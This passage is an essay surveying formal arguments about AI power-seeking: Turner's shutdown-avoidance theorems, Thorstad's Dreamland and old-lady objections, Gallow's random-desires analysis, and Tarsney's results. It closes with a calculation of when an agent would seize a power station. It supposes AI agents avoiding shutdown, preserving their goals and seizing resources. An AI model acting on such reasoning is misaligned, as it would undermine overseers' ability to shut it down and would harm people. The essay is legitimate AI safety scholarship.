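V*(*s*) is the discounted total reward that the agent gets from *s* onward if it follows the best policy, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. R(*s*) is the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's best option is to move to a state with reward 0.6 and stay there. The discounted rewards after the current one add up to 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6.

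This makes power easy to calculate when the agent is about to settle for good in one of *n* final states. Its power is then the average value of the best of the *n*. Suppose the states' values are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. On average, *n* such numbers divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the highest averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The agent's power is therefore 1/2 if shutdown is its only option, and 3/4 if it is in a room with three final states to choose from.

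Now suppose the agent can choose among ten final states, one of which is shutdown, and each is equally likely to be the best. An optimal agent then chooses shutdown a tenth of the time. With a hundred final states, it chooses shutdown only a hundredth of the time. It usually avoids shutdown because one of the alternatives is probably better, so it doesn't have to fear shutdown or value survival.

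But the agent gains less and less from each additional option. Its power is about 0.91 with ten final states and 0.99 with a hundred, so ninety extra options are worth only 0.08 to it on average. If it had to give up more than that to get them, it would usually do better with the ten it had. An agent can therefore be very likely to prefer something to shutdown even when it would give up little to get more power.

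### What "most" reward functions do

The result also holds when the values are not drawn uniformly. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose there are three final states worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and one of them is shutdown. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in only two of the six possible assignments. In this sense, most versions of the reward function make it best to avoid shutdown.

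Under their general theorem, if one part of an environment contains a copy of everything the agent could do in another, at least as many reassignments favour going to the larger part as to the smaller. The theorem's conditions are hard to meet at every discount rate. The theorems that apply more widely, including the one about shutdown, assume that the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run. An agent that discounts steeply cares mostly about its next few states and may not object to what happens after them.

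An optimal agent does not always go where it would have the most power. In one of the examples, going north lets the agent reach any of three final states, while going northeast lets it reach only two of them. Going north therefore gives it more power (3/4 versus 2/3). But two-thirds of the time, the best final state is one of the two it can reach by going northeast, and going north would then be a detour.

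The definition also assumes that the agent knows the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore suggest a second measure, based on the policies an agent knows how to find. Their example has five final states, two of which are almost impossible to discover. With uniformly distributed values, an agent that knows nothing about the environment and moves at random has a power of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 when it can find three of the states and to 5/6 when it can find all five. On this measure, an agent can gain power just by becoming more capable, without taking anything from anyone.

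Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will also tend to gather resources, to the detriment of other agents. But they say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power involves disempowering others, and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad first objects that the theorems do not show that an AI would try to take over. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help answer the claim that we could always switch off an AI that did try. Power in the model is only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to help humanity or save the whales.

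His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it might count a different number of sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 90 states and nine final states lie outside it. By the same reasoning as before, the best of the 99 states is in Dreamland ten times out of eleven, so most agents would go there and count sheep.

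If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong, it must be because an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. But then we can predict little about the agent's choices from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown relied on counting states.

Defenders could answer that most useful goals concern the outside world. If a system's goal is to make paperclips, the number of sheep it counts is irrelevant but the difference between a thousand paperclips and a million matters, so relative to that goal the states outside Dreamland are more varied. This seems a good answer, but it relies on information about the system's goal, and the theorems were supposed to work without that information.

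Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him prefer robbery, but this doesn't mean he could easily have been a robber. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the 24 possible rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

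So we can use the theorems to predict how a system will probably behave only if training is about equally likely to produce each rearrangement. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore mainly about training. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn values well enough to avoid disaster, and someone who doubts this will worry more about the number of bad possibilities.

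### If an agent's desires were random

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent will have desires and that we should treat them as random. He assigns each possible outcome a random value, independent of the others, with none favoured in advance. He then proves that, for any two acts, such as dancing the Macarena and seizing a power station, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

When an agent with random desires has more than two acts to choose from, it is more likely to choose some than others. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over its possible outcomes, so it tends to fall near the middle. If the values are normally distributed, the expected utility of a coin toss between two outcomes varies only about 71% as much as the value of a single certain outcome. The certain outcome is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst option, and the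 agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think this favours acquiring resources or technology, since the results of inventing new technology are often hard to predict.

An agent with random desires will also tend to favour keeping them. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. Keeping them lets it pick the better of two results instead of getting only one. If the values of all three results (A or B with its desires kept, and A with them changed) come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three. Gallow assumes here that the agent judges the change by its present desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

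The third tendency is to prefer actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes in all, it takes today's only a tenth of the time, for the same reason that an optimal agent rarely accepts shutdown.

But an agent can prefer having more choices without preferring to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six but otherwise gives it the same choice again. An agent that picks a complete plan and sticks to it is much more likely to start by playing roulette, because many more plans begin that way. In an online comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow adds that plans for seeking power are more numerous than others but leave more to chance. These two tendencies have opposite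 effects, and he says he has no idea which is stronger.

These tendencies may also be small. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome.

His assumption that the values are independent strongly affects this conclusion, because it allows an agent to love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. Real goals are usually more orderly. A system that wants paperclips will value similar numbers of them similarly, and probably won't care about unrelated things it did along the way. Money and energy would help such a system more reliably than Gallow's even odds suggest, but, as with Dreamland, we can say this only because we have assumed something about what it wants.

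### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the thesis from weaker assumptions. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of values is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

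The clearest case is a new position that widens this range in every direction. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In its present position, an agent can give any one of them a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the other two. In the new position, it could give any one of them 90%, leaving 5% for each of the others. Moving would raise the chance of success from 50% to 90% for an agent that values only one outcome, and cut the risk from 25% to 5% for an agent that wants only to avoid one. Tarsney proves that a maximizer whose desires meet his assumptions is practically certain to prefer the new position in cases like this, and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

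If a new position adds options without removing any, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it, though it may not care about the added options. Under some simplifying assumptions, survival fits this description, because an agent that is still running can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore it.

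Most real choices involve giving something up, which may make it impossible to say which position gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could predict the choices of every kind of maximizer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that only wants to avoid one particular outcome would choose the first position, while an agent that only wants to bring one about would choose the second.

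An agent that is easy to please might give nine outcomes a value of 1 and the tenth a value of 0. It values the first position at 1 and the second at about 0.92. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a value of 1 and the other nine a value of 0. It values the first position at 0.11 and the second at 0.25. The two agents prefer different positions because they need different kinds of power, so we can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

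This matters less when the agents could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because both would want it. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts more about systems with a good chance of getting such power than about systems in a world like ours, with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things. An agent might not seek even nearly absolute power if it already had very good prospects or if seeking power had very serious downsides.

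One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Agents who want different things and won't defer to each other are more likely to have to compete for power. Tarsney stresses that he hasn't shown that real AI systems' goals will be anything like random.

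### Choosing without maximizing

Turner and colleagues, in their central theorems, and Gallow and Tarsney, in their work, assume an agent that already maximizes. Their results can support the step from maximizing to valuing power, but not the steps before it. Tarsney calls maximization a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the usual arguments that advanced AI must satisfy it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly predicts power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", which the agent that kept collecting keys did not do.

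*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that some of the results hold without maximizing. The way of choosing only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the paper's example from the game Pac-Man, the player can die by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. A maximizer survives under four of the six ways to assign three different values to these outcomes. A player that picks an outcome at random survives two times out of three. A player with a six-setting dial that runs into the ghost only at setting 1 survives at the other five. The theorem fails to apply only to a player that runs into the ghost at every setting.

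This makes the theorem more general but also weakens what "seeking power" means. The player that chooses at random will usually survive, but it wouldn't look for a way round an obstacle or give anything up to survive. The theorem is more worrying when the retargetable system is also good at pursuing its target. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful. This is plausible, since a general-purpose agent is useful largely because people can give it many different tasks.

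Some of the goals that biologists describe do not fit the theorem. A regulator with a set point stops when it reaches its target, and an agent could treat final states in a similar way. Suppose it accepts the first state it is offered that is worth at least 0.4. If the values are again random numbers between 0 and 1, it accepts an offer of shutdown 60% of the time, whether there are ten other states or a million. If every state is worth more than 0.4, it accepts shutdown however we rearrange the values, so it is not retargetable in the way the theorem requires.

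The 60% figure depends on the agent's standard and on whether it stops at the first acceptable option. An agent that insisted on at least 0.9 would accept shutdown only 10% of the time, like the maximizer with ten states. An agent with the lower standard of 0.4 would also choose shutdown only 10% of the time if it first listed all ten states and then picked at random among the good enough ones. Modest standards therefore make little difference if the agent keeps comparing alternatives after being offered an acceptable one.

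An agent that stops at the first state worth at least 0.4 gets about 0.7 on average, whereas a maximizer with ten states gets 0.91. Developers who compete on results may not want to accept the lower average. A 40% rate of refusing shutdown would also be far too high for a dangerous system, but developers don't have to leave the value of shutdown to chance.

Other kinds of goal would have different effects. A system that works by habit, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for spoiled food, doesn't weigh what its actions will achieve, so it has no reason to gather power as a means. Training could still give it a habit of gathering things, though. A system whose basic goal was to maintain itself would resist destruction without needing any further reason, but it might survive on very little, as a bacterial spore does.

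*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* applies Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is that some things are necessary if an end is to be achieved. On this view, people give AI systems their ends, but pursuing those ends for a long time in a particular environment still requires certain means. The paper concludes that we should manage instrumental goals instead of treating them as faults we can remove.

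It seems right that means can be necessary no matter who chose the end. But which means are necessary depends on the end, and developers have some control over the end. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk.

### More resources for more certainty

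Defenders of the argument can reply that a limited goal doesn't limit how certain an agent wants to be of achieving it. Bostrom, for example, describes a machine that keeps checking whether it really has 32 paperclips. An agent that wanted to keep a room at 20 degrees might likewise secure more and more fuel, because something could always go wrong. Tarsney gives this reply some support by describing an agent that is content with nearly every outcome but still wants the power to protect itself against the few bad ones.

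Suppose such an agent has a 99% chance of keeping the room at 20 degrees all winter, and each spare generator cuts the remaining risk of failure by 90%. The first generator raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If getting generators has no downside for the agent, it will always have a reason to get another. If it counts each one as equivalent to a 0.05-percentage-point drop in the chance of success, it will get two and stop.

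In the reply, an agent with a fixed target temperature is still a maximizer, because it always prefers a higher chance of keeping the room at that temperature. An ordinary thermostat has no such preference, since it measures only the present temperature and doesn't estimate its chance of failing next month. An agent that was satisfied with a 99% chance would buy no generators.

But an agent can be satisfied with less than certainty and still need a lot of resources if its task lasts long enough. A 1% risk of failure each year leaves only about a 37% chance of a century without failure. To raise that to 95%, the agent would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.05%. An agent told to keep the room warm until six o'clock has much less reason to secure resources.

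Whether the agent would take its extra resources from people depends partly on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose seizing a power station would cut the risk of running out of fuel from 1% to 0.01%, but with a 2% chance that people would destroy the agent for trying. Its total risk of failure would roughly double, so it would do better not to try. Gallow warns against assuming that an action's downsides shrink as intelligence rises, because they depend on what the agent wants, and we don't know what a superintelligent agent wants. But the chance of being destroyed doesn't depend on what the agent wants. If a more capable agent with the same goal had only a 0.1% chance of being destroyed, seizing the power station would cut its total risk to about 0.11%. It would then have a reason to go ahead, unless it also cared about the people who needed the electricity.
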